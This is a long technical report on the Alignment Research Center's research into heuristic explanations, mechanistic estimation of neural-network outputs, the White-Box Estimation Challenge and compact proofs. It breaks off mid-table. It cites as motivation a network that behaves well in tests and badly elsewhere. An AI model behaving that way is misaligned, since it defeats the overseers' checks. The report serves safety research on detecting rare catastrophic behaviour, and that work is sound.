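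This machine's behaviour has an explanation. In effect it stores a number x, which starts at 0. If x is a multiple of 3, the machine replaces it with (5x + 18)/3. If x leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, the machine replaces it with (5x + 22)/3, and if x leaves remainder 2, the machine stops. The numbers are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to 12,284. Each replacement takes about 5x²/9 steps, so the last few take millions. The long run also involves some luck, because x avoids remainder 2 fourteen times in a row. The chance of that is about 1 in 290, which is unremarkable among 17 trillion machines.

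Larger machines are a more serious problem. As k grows, the longest run of any k-state machine that stops grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Suppose a computer can calculate a default estimate of the chance that a machine stops only after more than t steps, and this estimate shrinks to zero as t grows. Then for large enough k, some machine that stops will run longer than the counting rule allows. By that estimate its run is an outrageous coincidence, and nobody has shown that every such machine has a short reason for stopping.

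The formal statements from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) avoid this difficulty by limiting the computation. A circuit has a fixed number of gates, and *Competing with sampling*, which extends ARC's ideas to Turing machines, stops each machine after a million steps. The critic's point therefore applies to the fully general principle, but not to the version ARC needs.

The reader also questioned the evidence for the principle. Mathematicians choose problems for their beauty, so their record of finding reasons may be weak evidence about arbitrary facts. Paul Christiano relies on this record in *Returning to ARC*. He argues that when a simple computational experiment has surprised people, such as simulated billiard balls gathering on one side of a table, they have essentially always come to understand why. Hilton's counting rule removes the need for taste in deciding which facts are surprising,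 but it can't correct for bias in the record of which surprising facts turned out to have reasons.

### A conjecture that ARC could not explain

David Matolcsi's three posts on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) agenda include some facts from ordinary mathematics that may have no short explanation. ARC recommends the posts in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. Matolcsi finds the no-coincidence principle dubious but plausible. As he states it, the explanation of a surprising fact should not be much longer than the fact itself, provided we write both in the right language. ARC looked for such explanations for many famous theorems and conjectures, and nearly always found a heuristic argument that seemed simple enough.

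One of the three awkward cases is the Basel problem, which is to find the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …. The answer is π²/6, and Leonhard Euler found a short argument for it. The function sin x ÷ x is zero at ±π, ±2π and so on, so he wrote it as the product (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)…, as if it were a polynomial. It also equals 1 − x²/6 + …, and comparing the x² terms gives the answer. Another case is Jacobi's four-square theorem: the number of ways to write n as a sum of four squares is eight times the sum of the divisors of n that are not multiples of 4. Matolcsi isn't convinced that the simplest explanations of these facts are as simple as the facts. But ARC allows an explanation to be longer by a constant factor, so a single theorem can't settle the matter.

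The most worrying case is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. This one has order 4, meaning four rows:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + |
| + | − | + | − |
| + | + | − | − |
| + | − | − | + |

The order of a Hadamard matrix must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. The Hadamard conjecture is that one exists for every multiple of 4. Most mathematicians believe it, but ARC found no simple argument for it. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC is more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. Matolcsi calls this "an awkward thing to be a foundation belief in an alignment agenda".

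A rough count shows the difficulty. A table of order 668 has 446,224 entries and 222,778 pairs of rows. Two random rows agree in exactly half their places about 3% of the time, and in a Hadamard matrix every pair of rows must do so. If we treat the pairs as independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of this order is about 10^(−202,000).

Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, reports that Levent Alpöge and collaborators, working with Claude, announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668, along with matrices for every other unsettled order up to 2,000. Order 668 had been the smallest unsettled case since 2005.

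A possible structure can make the table's existence unsurprising. A standard construction builds the table from four blocks of 167 rows, where each row of a block repeats the one above it, shifted by one place. This leaves only 668 signs to choose, but it reduces the number of conditions from 222,778 to 83, each of which random signs satisfy with a probability of about 6%. The expected number of solutions is then about 2⁶⁶⁸ × 0.06⁸³, or roughly 10¹⁰⁰.

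By the same count, though, the expected number falls below one for orders above about 167,000. The construction is therefore a good reason to expect Hadamard matrices of moderate size, but not of every size the conjecture covers. If all those orders have one, then by the principle, there must be some further reason.

### Structure and leftover randomness

To say how much of an object an explanation should cover, we need a way to separate its structure from its random details. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This might be 100 bits for a million zeros, but it is almost certainly about a million bits for a million coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string.

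Sophistication is meant to measure how much structure a string has. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure this, because it is highest for random strings, which have no structure. Sophistication is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. The information needed to pick the string out of that set should look random.

| String of a million bits | Kolmogorov complexity | Set in which it is typical | Bits to pick it out of the set |
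|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 100 | the string alone | 0 |
| 0101…, with 1% of the bits flipped at random | about 81,000 | strings that differ from 0101… in 10,000 places | about 81,000 |
| Coin tosses | about a million | all strings of a million bits | a million |

A short program can describe each of these sets, so all three strings have low sophistication. The separation is clearest in the noisy pattern, where we can explain why most of the bits alternate, but there is no reason why one particular bit flipped and its neighbour did not.

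The Alignment Research Center's idea of an explanation divides a circuit in the same way. *Competing with sampling* describes a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, where the default estimate is 50%. For a random function of 100 bits, 49% would be more than twenty trillion standard deviations from the expected value. But if only the first ten bits affect the output, there are just 1,024 cases, and the circuit outputs 1 in about 502 of them, which is within one standard deviation (16) of the expected 512.

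The explanation in this case is that only ten bits matter. ARC calls the remaining shortfall "unexplainable randomness", which an algorithm can measure by trying the 1,024 cases. A fact can therefore look outrageous and still have a reason that leaves some of the details unexplained.

### Compression with a time limit

Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed in June 2026 that certain kinds of compression are the best way to describe structure to an algorithm. In ARC's overview of its research, he notes that any strange property of a model lowers its Kolmogorov complexity.

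ARC's circuits that have P can be described in fewer bits than other circuits, but the shorter description is of no use to a fast verifier. Specifying a circuit with n = 16 takes about 92,700 bits. If about 1 circuit in 10³⁹⁴ has P, as the earlier count of flipped wires suggests, we could list all the circuits that have P and specify one by its position in the list. This would save about 1,300 bits, less the few needed to describe the list. But to recover the circuit from its position, we would have to test about 10^27,907 circuits on some four billion inputs each.

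In *refuting NCP*, Westover expects the principle to fail in general but to hold for many roughly compressible systems, for "dumb reasons". Compression without a time limit is one such reason.

The overview's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games only by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random seed are enough to reproduce all its weights. That description is very short, but using it means repeating the training. Winer therefore favours measures that count only programs that finish within a given time.

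Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. For instance, a program that contained the weights from halfway through training would be far longer than the rules and the seed, but would need to do only half the training. The finished weights would come last in the series and need no training. The hope is to present an unusual set of weights as a typical draw from some other distribution, so that methods that work for random networks also work on it.

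This is a research direction, not yet a method. Winer describes many of the ideas as half-baked and blames this on ARC's lack of fully understood examples.

### Networks that memorise noise

Some networks reach low loss only by memorizing their training data. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave 50,000 small photographs random labels from ten categories and trained image-recognition networks on them. One standard network, with about 1.6 million weights, learned every label. It did no better than guessing on new photographs, because the random labels had no pattern to learn.

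The list of random labels takes up about 166,000 bits, and no shorter explanation of the network's success exists, because random labels can't be compressed. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the researcher who had returned to ARC accepted that the same is true of any function chosen at random, whose outputs are brute facts.

This is consistent with the principle. The network takes about 53 million bits to specify at 32 bits per weight, so by the counting rule we should expect an enormous number of networks of that size to fit 166,000 bits of labels by chance. The explanation is also about 300 times shorter than the network.

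In practice, networks store much less than their size would allow. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained GPT-type models on random strings and found that they could hold about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had used invented biographies to show that models hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight.

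At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could store 3.6 trillion bits. The imaginary language model in the previous section saved 100 trillion bits on its training text compared with a random network, so word-for-word storage could account for at most 3.6% of the saving. The rest would have to come from regularities the model uses repeatedly, some as simple as "Obama" following "Barack".

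### No longer than the network

Matolcsi points out that the reasons for such regularities lie outside the network. A full explanation of why "Obama" follows "Barack" would include the 2008 election and everything that led up to it. If an AI system runs programs or searches the web, its success also depends on the software and on what other people have written. ARC decided that an explanation should cover whatever the model has learned about these outside causes. Matolcsi never understood how this could explain the system's actual success rather than its beliefs about its success.

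As of 2026, ARC would learn such outside facts separately, by prediction. One such fact might be that a calculator gives accurate results. ARC expects these facts to form a giant collection of simple statements that corresponds very roughly to a subset of the model's weights.

"Short" can therefore mean little more than "no longer than the network", up to a constant factor. A stricter limit would fail for any network that had memorised as much noise as it could hold. Even this limit applies only to typical questions about the network. ARC's researcher concedes that a question requiring n bits to specify may need another n bits of advice, since someone could have searched through 2ⁿ questions to find one with a very unusual answer.

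For a model with a trillion weights, ARC hopes for an explanation that is roughly a trillion numbers long. At one number per second, a person would need more than 30,000 years to read it.

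## Estimating a network's average output without sampling

An explanation with a trillion entries is only useful if an algorithm can calculate something from it. Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on using explanations to estimate a network's average output over all its inputs. If we attach a detector that turns each response into 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of a catastrophe.

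The usual way to estimate an average is to run the network on random inputs, which works badly for rare events. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center imagines a catastrophe detector that outputs 1 only if three conditions hold. Each holds on one input in a million, independently of the others, so the detector outputs 1 with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one such input, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply them.

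### The matching sampling principle

If we average N random runs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC uses this error as the standard other methods should meet. It writes ε² for 1/N, so a smaller ε means more runs and a smaller error.

According to the matching sampling principle (MSP), every architecture, meaning a network's layout without any particular weights, has an estimator that can match sampling. For each setting of the weights, the estimator receives an explanation that is at most a constant number of times as long as the list of weights. It must then meet three conditions for every ε:

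- It takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output.
- It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator may take as long as about 10,000 runs of the network, and its error must be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation. Sampling meets the first two conditions on average, so the principle would be trivial without the third.

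ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces its estimate from the network's structure. ARC gives the example of a network that takes n bits and whose average output is 0 by a simple default estimate. Suppose we run it on a hundred inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. Without further explanation, a mechanistic estimator has to give 100/2ⁿ, which is about 10⁻¹³ when n = 50, because it counts the hundred checked inputs and keeps the default of 0 for all the others. If the network does return 1 on every input, ARC believes there is a short explanation, and the estimator may give 1 once it has that explanation.

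This is counterintuitive, but it guards against a network that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. In a 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center, Michael Winer states the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. It also applies to parts of a network. If two units rise and fall together on a hundred inputs, a mechanistic estimator can't assume they do so on the rest.

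The rule does allow random choices about what to check. In Winer's example, the task is to estimate the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. By default, we expect the two scores to be equally common and unrelated from one number to the next, so our initial estimate is 0. If we then check 1,000 random numbers, a mechanistic estimator divides their total score by 2³⁰, which changes the estimate by less than one millionth. Sampling divides the same total by 1,000, which gives a typical error of 0.03. The true average is at most a few hundred-thousandths, because the total grows only about as fast as the square root of the limit, so the mechanistic estimate is around a thousand times closer.

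This works only because the default is right. If the scores were correlated in a way nobody had noticed, the estimate could be badly wrong. ARC claims that some heuristic argument would then reveal the correlation, and the estimator could use that argument as advice. The MSP therefore depends on the no-coincidence principle.

Winer warns that the overview does not fully explain what "mechanistic" means. ARC says its researchers have firm enough opinions about the word to guide their work. But until someone defines the term, nobody can prove or refute the principle in general, so the evidence has to come from particular cases.

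### Why structure should be enough

The circuit from the previous section outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs and depends on only ten of its 100 input bits. It shows why ARC expects the principle to hold. Sampling takes about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from the default of 50%.

The explanation mentions only that ten bits matter, and leaves out the figure of 49%. The estimator runs the circuit on as many of the 1,024 cases as it has time for and counts each of the others as one half. If we treat the outputs in those cases as coin tosses, the typical errors are as follows:

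| Runs | Sampling | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 percentage points | 1.55 |
| 256 | 3.1 | 1.35 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |

The mechanistic error is never more than half the sampling error, but with about 512 runs it is close to half. This is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. Once the structure is known, some randomness may remain, and there may be time to check much of it but not all. In that case, even the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere will beat it by a wide margin on trained networks, which have far more structure.

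### Explanations that give away the answer

As stated so far, the principle has a loophole. The explanation could contain the average output, and the estimator could copy it.

ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input, called the context. For example, the context could be a chess position, and the ordinary input could be the random choices two programs make as they play on from it. The explanation has to be fixed first. The estimator then receives a random context and must estimate the average result for that context. If the context has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ different averages, far too many to list. Writing c for the context, the second condition becomes

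average over c of (estimate for c − true average for c)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance for c.

ARC does not require the estimator to be accurate for every context, because a context could be a program for the network to run. The explanation can't depend on the context, so the estimator would otherwise have to predict the behaviour of every possible program without an explanation of that behaviour.

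Unlike ARC's verifier for circuits, the estimator may trust the explanation without checking it. ARC also considered a version in which the estimator can check the explanation, but that version would have to allow more time, by a factor equal to the number of bits in the weights. For example, suppose that each setting of 100 bits of weights gives an unrelated random function on a million inputs, and someone picks the setting whose average output is furthest from one half. That average will be about 0.6 percentage points away from one half, with no structure to account for the difference. Sampling becomes more accurate than the default estimate of one half after about 7,000 runs. With 100 times as many runs, a mechanistic estimator could check most of the million inputs and would not need to trust the explanation.

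### Finding the explanation during training

The MSP guarantees only that a good explanation exists. ARC's "train and explain" version also requires a way to find it. A training algorithm turns a random seed into weights, and an explaining algorithm turns the same seed into an explanation, with a running time at most a constant multiple of the training algorithm's. This formalizes ARC's plan to record structure as it forms during training. The error bound applies on average over seeds as well as contexts.

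If explaining took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe. The original principle is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited time, so training can find the worst possible weights and explaining can find the most helpful explanation.

ARC also considers the most general architecture, a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. In this case, ARC treats the weights as a program with a time limit. A solution for this architecture would give a solution for every other one, because we can rewrite any network as a program only a constant amount longer than its weights.

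Another version of this has no advice, and the program itself is the random context. The permitted error shrinks to zero as ε does, and every program has some chance of being drawn. The estimator would therefore have to converge on the right answer for every program, however slowly, which would probably require a systematic search for structure. ARC calls this version "arguably bold". In 2026, an internal OpenAI model refuted the conjecture described earlier, which was also about estimating averages more efficiently than by sampling.

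One possible route to the MSP uses compression. ARC calls a program efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can quickly reconstruct it and then run it. The plan is to find an estimator that needs no advice and works for every program that isn't efficiently compressible. For any other program, a compressed version would serve as the explanation. The estimator would check that the short program reconstructs the long one and then analyse the short one instead. The plan assumes that any structure that could mislead an estimator would also let us shorten the program.

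ARC no longer thinks this works quite as stated. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, describes a model that begins by applying a one-way function to its own weights. Suppose the function's output has a simple pattern, and the model then uses only that output. The pattern affects the model's behaviour, but recovering the weights from it would require reversing the function, which is too hard. So the weights have no efficient compression, although the output does. In such a case, ARC suggests compressing the output instead.

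### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

ARC's completed results are about random objects, which ARC expects to need no explanation because they have no structure to point out. The average-case form of the MSP only requires a mechanistic estimator to match sampling on average over random instances of an architecture.

The first problem was to estimate the probability that a random point in n-dimensional space lies on the positive side of each of k random directions. This is also the probability that all k units in a one-layer ReLU network are active. The default estimate is 1/2ᵏ, which is 1/4 for two directions. But the true probability is 1/3 if the two directions are 60 degrees apart, and 1/6 if they are 120 degrees apart. When k is large, the estimator has to combine many such corrections.

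ARC's method starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere. It multiplies this by a function that is 1 on the positive side of the first direction and 0 on the other side, and replaces the product with the closest polynomial of low degree. It repeats this step for each remaining direction, then calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. The degree is the largest d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², where n is the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, with time for a million runs, the degree is 3. Fitting the polynomials in the straightforward way would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, but ARC reduced this to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, by using Hermite polynomials.

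The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this a deduction–projection estimator because it alternates between an exact step and a simplifying one. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains what to discard when simplifying. The remaining factors are random, but we know how they are drawn, so we can work out which features of the current function are likely to affect the final average and keep only those.

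The same approach can count the ways to satisfy a random formula with three letters in each bracket. A random choice of values makes any one bracket true with probability 7/8, so two brackets with no letters in common are both true with probability 49/64, or about 77%. The probability rises to 78% if the same letter appears in both brackets, and falls to 75% if one contains a letter and the other its opposite. The estimator has to track how these small differences build up over many brackets.

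A third application is to permanents of random matrices. Matching sampling is easy if the entries are −1 or 1, because the terms of the permanent are uncorrelated, so we can calculate some of them and count the rest as zero. It is harder if the entries are 0 or 1. ARC roughly matches or outperforms sampling on half-spaces and formulas, up to logarithmic factors, but falls further behind sampling on these permanents.

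### Cumulant propagation

For random neural networks, ARC uses cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided a quantity is and how three quantities vary together. A bell curve's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

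The method carries these numbers through the network one layer at a time, without running the network on any input:

1. The inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, so each has variance 1 and all other cumulants are zero.
2. When a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, the new cumulants follow exactly from the old ones. For example, the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.
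3. When the layer applies its activation function, an infinite sum gives the new cumulants in terms of the old ones. The algorithm keeps only the most important terms, up to some maximum order K.
4. After the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimates of the average outputs.

We can follow this by hand for two ReLU units. Suppose each receives a bell-curve signal with average 0 and variance 1, and the covariance of the two signals is 0.5. After ReLU, each signal has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Their covariance is

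0.125 + 0.0199 + 0.0004 + … ≈ 0.145.

A unit in the next layer subtracts the second signal from the first and applies ReLU again. The difference has average 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.145 ≈ 0.391. If it followed a bell curve, the unit's average output would be 0.399 × √0.391, or about 0.249. The true value is 0.199. The estimate is too high because the difference is exactly zero a third of the time, which never happens with a bell curve. The difference has a fourth-order cumulant of about 0.30, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 0.229.

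The error is this large because the last unit combines only two signals. In a wide network, each unit adds up hundreds of signals, so their total is much closer to a bell curve. The covariance between two different units is also small, typically about 1/√n in a network of width n, or 0.06 when n = 256. The later terms of the sum contain higher powers of this number, so they quickly become negligible.

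A unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so leaving out terms here would cause a lasting error. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, avoid this by also expanding the powers of the activation function, which lets them treat repeated units separately. They also add one extra number when K is odd. With these two adjustments, the error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the networks got wider, whereas it stopped falling without them.

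Dunbar and Aaronson's calculation for random networks, described earlier, used fixed inputs and averaged over random weights. Here the weights are fixed and the inputs are random, so the average depends on the network.

### How much faster is it?

Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of order ε for a network of width n and fixed depth. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm achieves the same order of error in time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, though they expect the result to extend to others. It also requires ε² to be at most about 1/n². For a width of 256, sampling needs roughly 65,000 runs to reach that accuracy.

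To reach this speed, the algorithm has to store the third-order cumulants compactly. At width 256, a full table of them has about 17 million entries. Wu and colleagues write the table as a combination of much smaller ones and keep it in that form from layer to layer. Without this improvement, their method would, in theory, do only as well as sampling.

A theorem about very wide networks doesn't establish how wide a network must be for the result to hold, so the researchers also tested random ReLU networks of width 256. They compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion runs. With four hidden layers, their best algorithms were more accurate than sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations for the same error. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the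 method was less accurate than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

The results for rare events are closer to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if the signal is above 3 and 0 otherwise. They estimated how often the modified network outputs 1, using about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. For an event with a probability of two in a million, that many runs would almost always produce no examples. If one occurred, sampling would overestimate the probability about a hundredfold. At such probabilities, the mechanistic estimate had a typical error of less than 30%. It remained better than the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

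The algorithms were often slower than sampling in running time. Most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which computers do very efficiently, but the small share of other operations took up most of the time. ARC did not seriously try to optimise these operations and expects that more programming effort would solve the problem.

Depth is a more fundamental limit. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)ᴷ for a network with L hidden layers, so tracking more cumulants would help only if the network is much wider than it is deep. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, or when the width is fixed and the required accuracy keeps rising.

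For wide and fairly shallow networks, these results support the first half of the claim this report began with. The algorithm's default estimate was more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, even though nobody gave it an explanation of any particular network. ARC compares this to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The next step would be to update the estimate after each step of training.

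Deep random networks are a harder test. Their weights also have no special structure, so if a mechanistic estimate fails, a missing explanation can't be the reason. Either a better default estimate exists, or the average-case MSP is false for these networks.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC made this problem a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, organised with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests. A warm-up round opened in late May 2026. Entrants wrote programs that took the weights of random ReLU networks and estimated the networks' average outputs within a fixed budget of operations. The rules allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

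AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. Entrants found many ways to get a more accurate estimate from the same number of runs. One is to pair every random input with its negative, so that the inputs average exactly zero. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, an entrant also adjusted the inputs so that their covariances were exactly right, which halved the squared error.

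Other entrants replaced random inputs with a fixed set of directions spread evenly through space. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one such entry, which scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. Although these directions aren't random, the method still fails Winer's test because it assumes that the network behaves on other inputs as it does on the chosen ones.

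Mechanistic methods also improved. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) singles out an entry by Team Puffi that approximated the fourth-order cumulants with at most four patterns per layer. Its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method, and it was more accurate than the full fourth-order method while using a small fraction of the computation. Its error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread directions.

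One entrant compared a mechanistic method with ordinary sampling, at a matched budget, on networks of different shapes. Each figure below, from *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, is the mechanistic method's squared error divided by sampling's, so a value below 1 means the mechanistic method was more accurate.

| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
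| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

The two methods performed almost equally well on the networks in the first phase. The improved forms of sampling were several times better than ordinary sampling, so they outperformed the method that doesn't use sampling.

For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant propagation more competitive. It did become more competitive, at least among the methods that entrants have described. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a mechanistic estimator that ranked about tenth in September 2026 and scored about 200 times better than sampling. ARC's example program, which tracked only averages and covariances, had a squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Adding third-order cumulants reduced this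 to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, and adding an approximation of the fourth-order ones roughly halved the remaining error.

ARC's third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the permitted budget at this size, so 504aldo had to find a version that needed less computation. Much of the computation goes into tracking how each layer's departure from the bell curve affects all the later layers. Ignoring even one layer's contribution roughly quadrupled the final error. The estimator also relies on a small table of constants fitted to eight example networks, so it is not derived entirely by deduction.

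The second phase shows that the advantage of mechanistic methods at large widths extends to 16 layers, twice the depth at which ARC's method had begun to perform poorly at width 256. Because the network shape changed, the results don't establish that mechanistic methods are best for random networks in general.

Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The final ranking depends on how the programs perform on new networks, and the organisers appear not to have published it by early December. In September, the leading entries were more accurate than 504aldo's and used less of the budget, but 504aldo did not know how those entries worked.

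## Evidence from trained networks

Random networks can only test the default estimate. To test the second half of the claim, we need trained networks, and we need to know how short an explanation can be while still accounting for their behaviour. Most of the precise answers so far come from tiny networks trained on simple tasks.

### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ARC-funded researchers Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and 8,320 weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so running a network on all of them proves how accurate it is. That proof is very long and takes no insight. Someone who understands how the network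 works should be able to write a shorter one, so the researchers used proof length to measure understanding.

These networks rely on attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each item in the input contributes to the output. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number. The network then outputs the number that gets the most attention. The table shows the accuracy that some of the proofs based on this explanation could guarantee, averaged over the 151 networks. The last column shows how many numbers we would still have to measure to describe a network's behaviour completely if the explanation is right.

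| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Analyse the network's parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group similar inputs together | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention weights | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Simplify them further | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

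These explanations are short by ARC's standard. The last two leave about half as many numbers unexplained as the network has weights, compared with a billion in a full table of its outputs. But they guarantee much less accuracy than the networks achieve.

Much of the loss comes from requiring a proof. Each simplification introduces small errors, and a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. For example, a thousand errors of 0.01 could add up to 10, but if their signs are random, the total is usually about 0.3. In one case, the worst possible error was so much larger than the actual error that the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

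Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. This is consistent with the no-coincidence principle, because under the presumption of independence we expect unrelated errors to cancel, and only a failure to cancel would need a reason. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments.

### Clock arithmetic

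Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 59. It has 512 hidden units and is right on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles. They had also found that the hidden layer receives half the angle of the sum and doubles it, but only by running every input.

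Suppose θ is the angle for the correct sum and γ is the angle for a possible answer. Each hidden unit has an angle of its own, φ. It applies ReLU to cos(θ/2 + φ) and adds the result, multiplied by cos(γ + 2φ), to that answer's score. If there were infinitely many units with evenly spaced angles, the total would be

∫ ReLU(cos(θ/2 + φ)) × cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − γ),

where φ runs once round the circle. This is largest when γ equals θ, so the correct answer gets the highest score. A real network has finitely many units, and each one acts like a rectangle in an approximation of the area under the curve.

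For the network's four sets of angles, the sum over its units differs from the exact integral by only 3% to 5%. When Yip and colleagues used this explanation to bound the difference, in time proportional to the number of weights, they could prove only that it was at most 48% to 70%. They say the bound is loose because they don't fully understand how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

According to the formula, the scores should become weak for certain pairs of numbers, but they didn't. This discrepancy also had a short explanation. The researchers traced it to a second, fainter signal in each unit, at twice the frequency of the main one, which supplies the missing strength for those pairs.

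The explanation requires the input and output frequencies of every unit to match. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 met this requirement, and another 27 had fewer than ten mismatched units.

### When a better explanation turned up

A poor result can mean that no short explanation exists or that nobody has found it yet. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where we can tell which. The researchers trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer, to take two shuffles of five objects and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The 120 possible shuffles give 14,400 pairs.

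Earlier researchers had published two different explanations of such networks, each based on real regularities in the weights. Wu and colleagues turned one of them into a proof method, but it could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks. They then found that the weights also encode a set of points that each shuffle rearranges among themselves. For four objects, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five they can be evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space.

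If a network with exactly this structure were right on one pair, it would be right on every pair, so a single run would be enough to check it. The explanation is a list that assigns each hidden unit to its set of points. A verifier uses the list to build the ideal network, then calculates how far the real network could be from it. An incorrect list can never make this verifier overstate a network's accuracy, so it meets a stricter standard than the verifier in ARC's circuit conjecture.

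The new explanation guaranteed accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. The networks were the same as before, so for those 45 the earlier failure was due to the explanation, not a lack of structure.

The new method guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. Many of these networks departed from the pattern. Some lacked units for certain pairs of points, while others had larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests that training had found a poorer solution. The researchers concluded that a good guarantee strongly supports an explanation, but a poor one is only weak evidence against it.

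They also tried a more common test, altering parts of a network to see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. The older explanation did about as well on this test even for a network to which it could not apply.

### Ten weights, 32 weights and 432 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC counts a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy as an explanation, without requiring a proof. It judges the estimate by how close it comes to the true accuracy for a given amount of computation.

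ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. After each number, the network updates its hidden units using the same weights as before, so a longer list makes the network deeper.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
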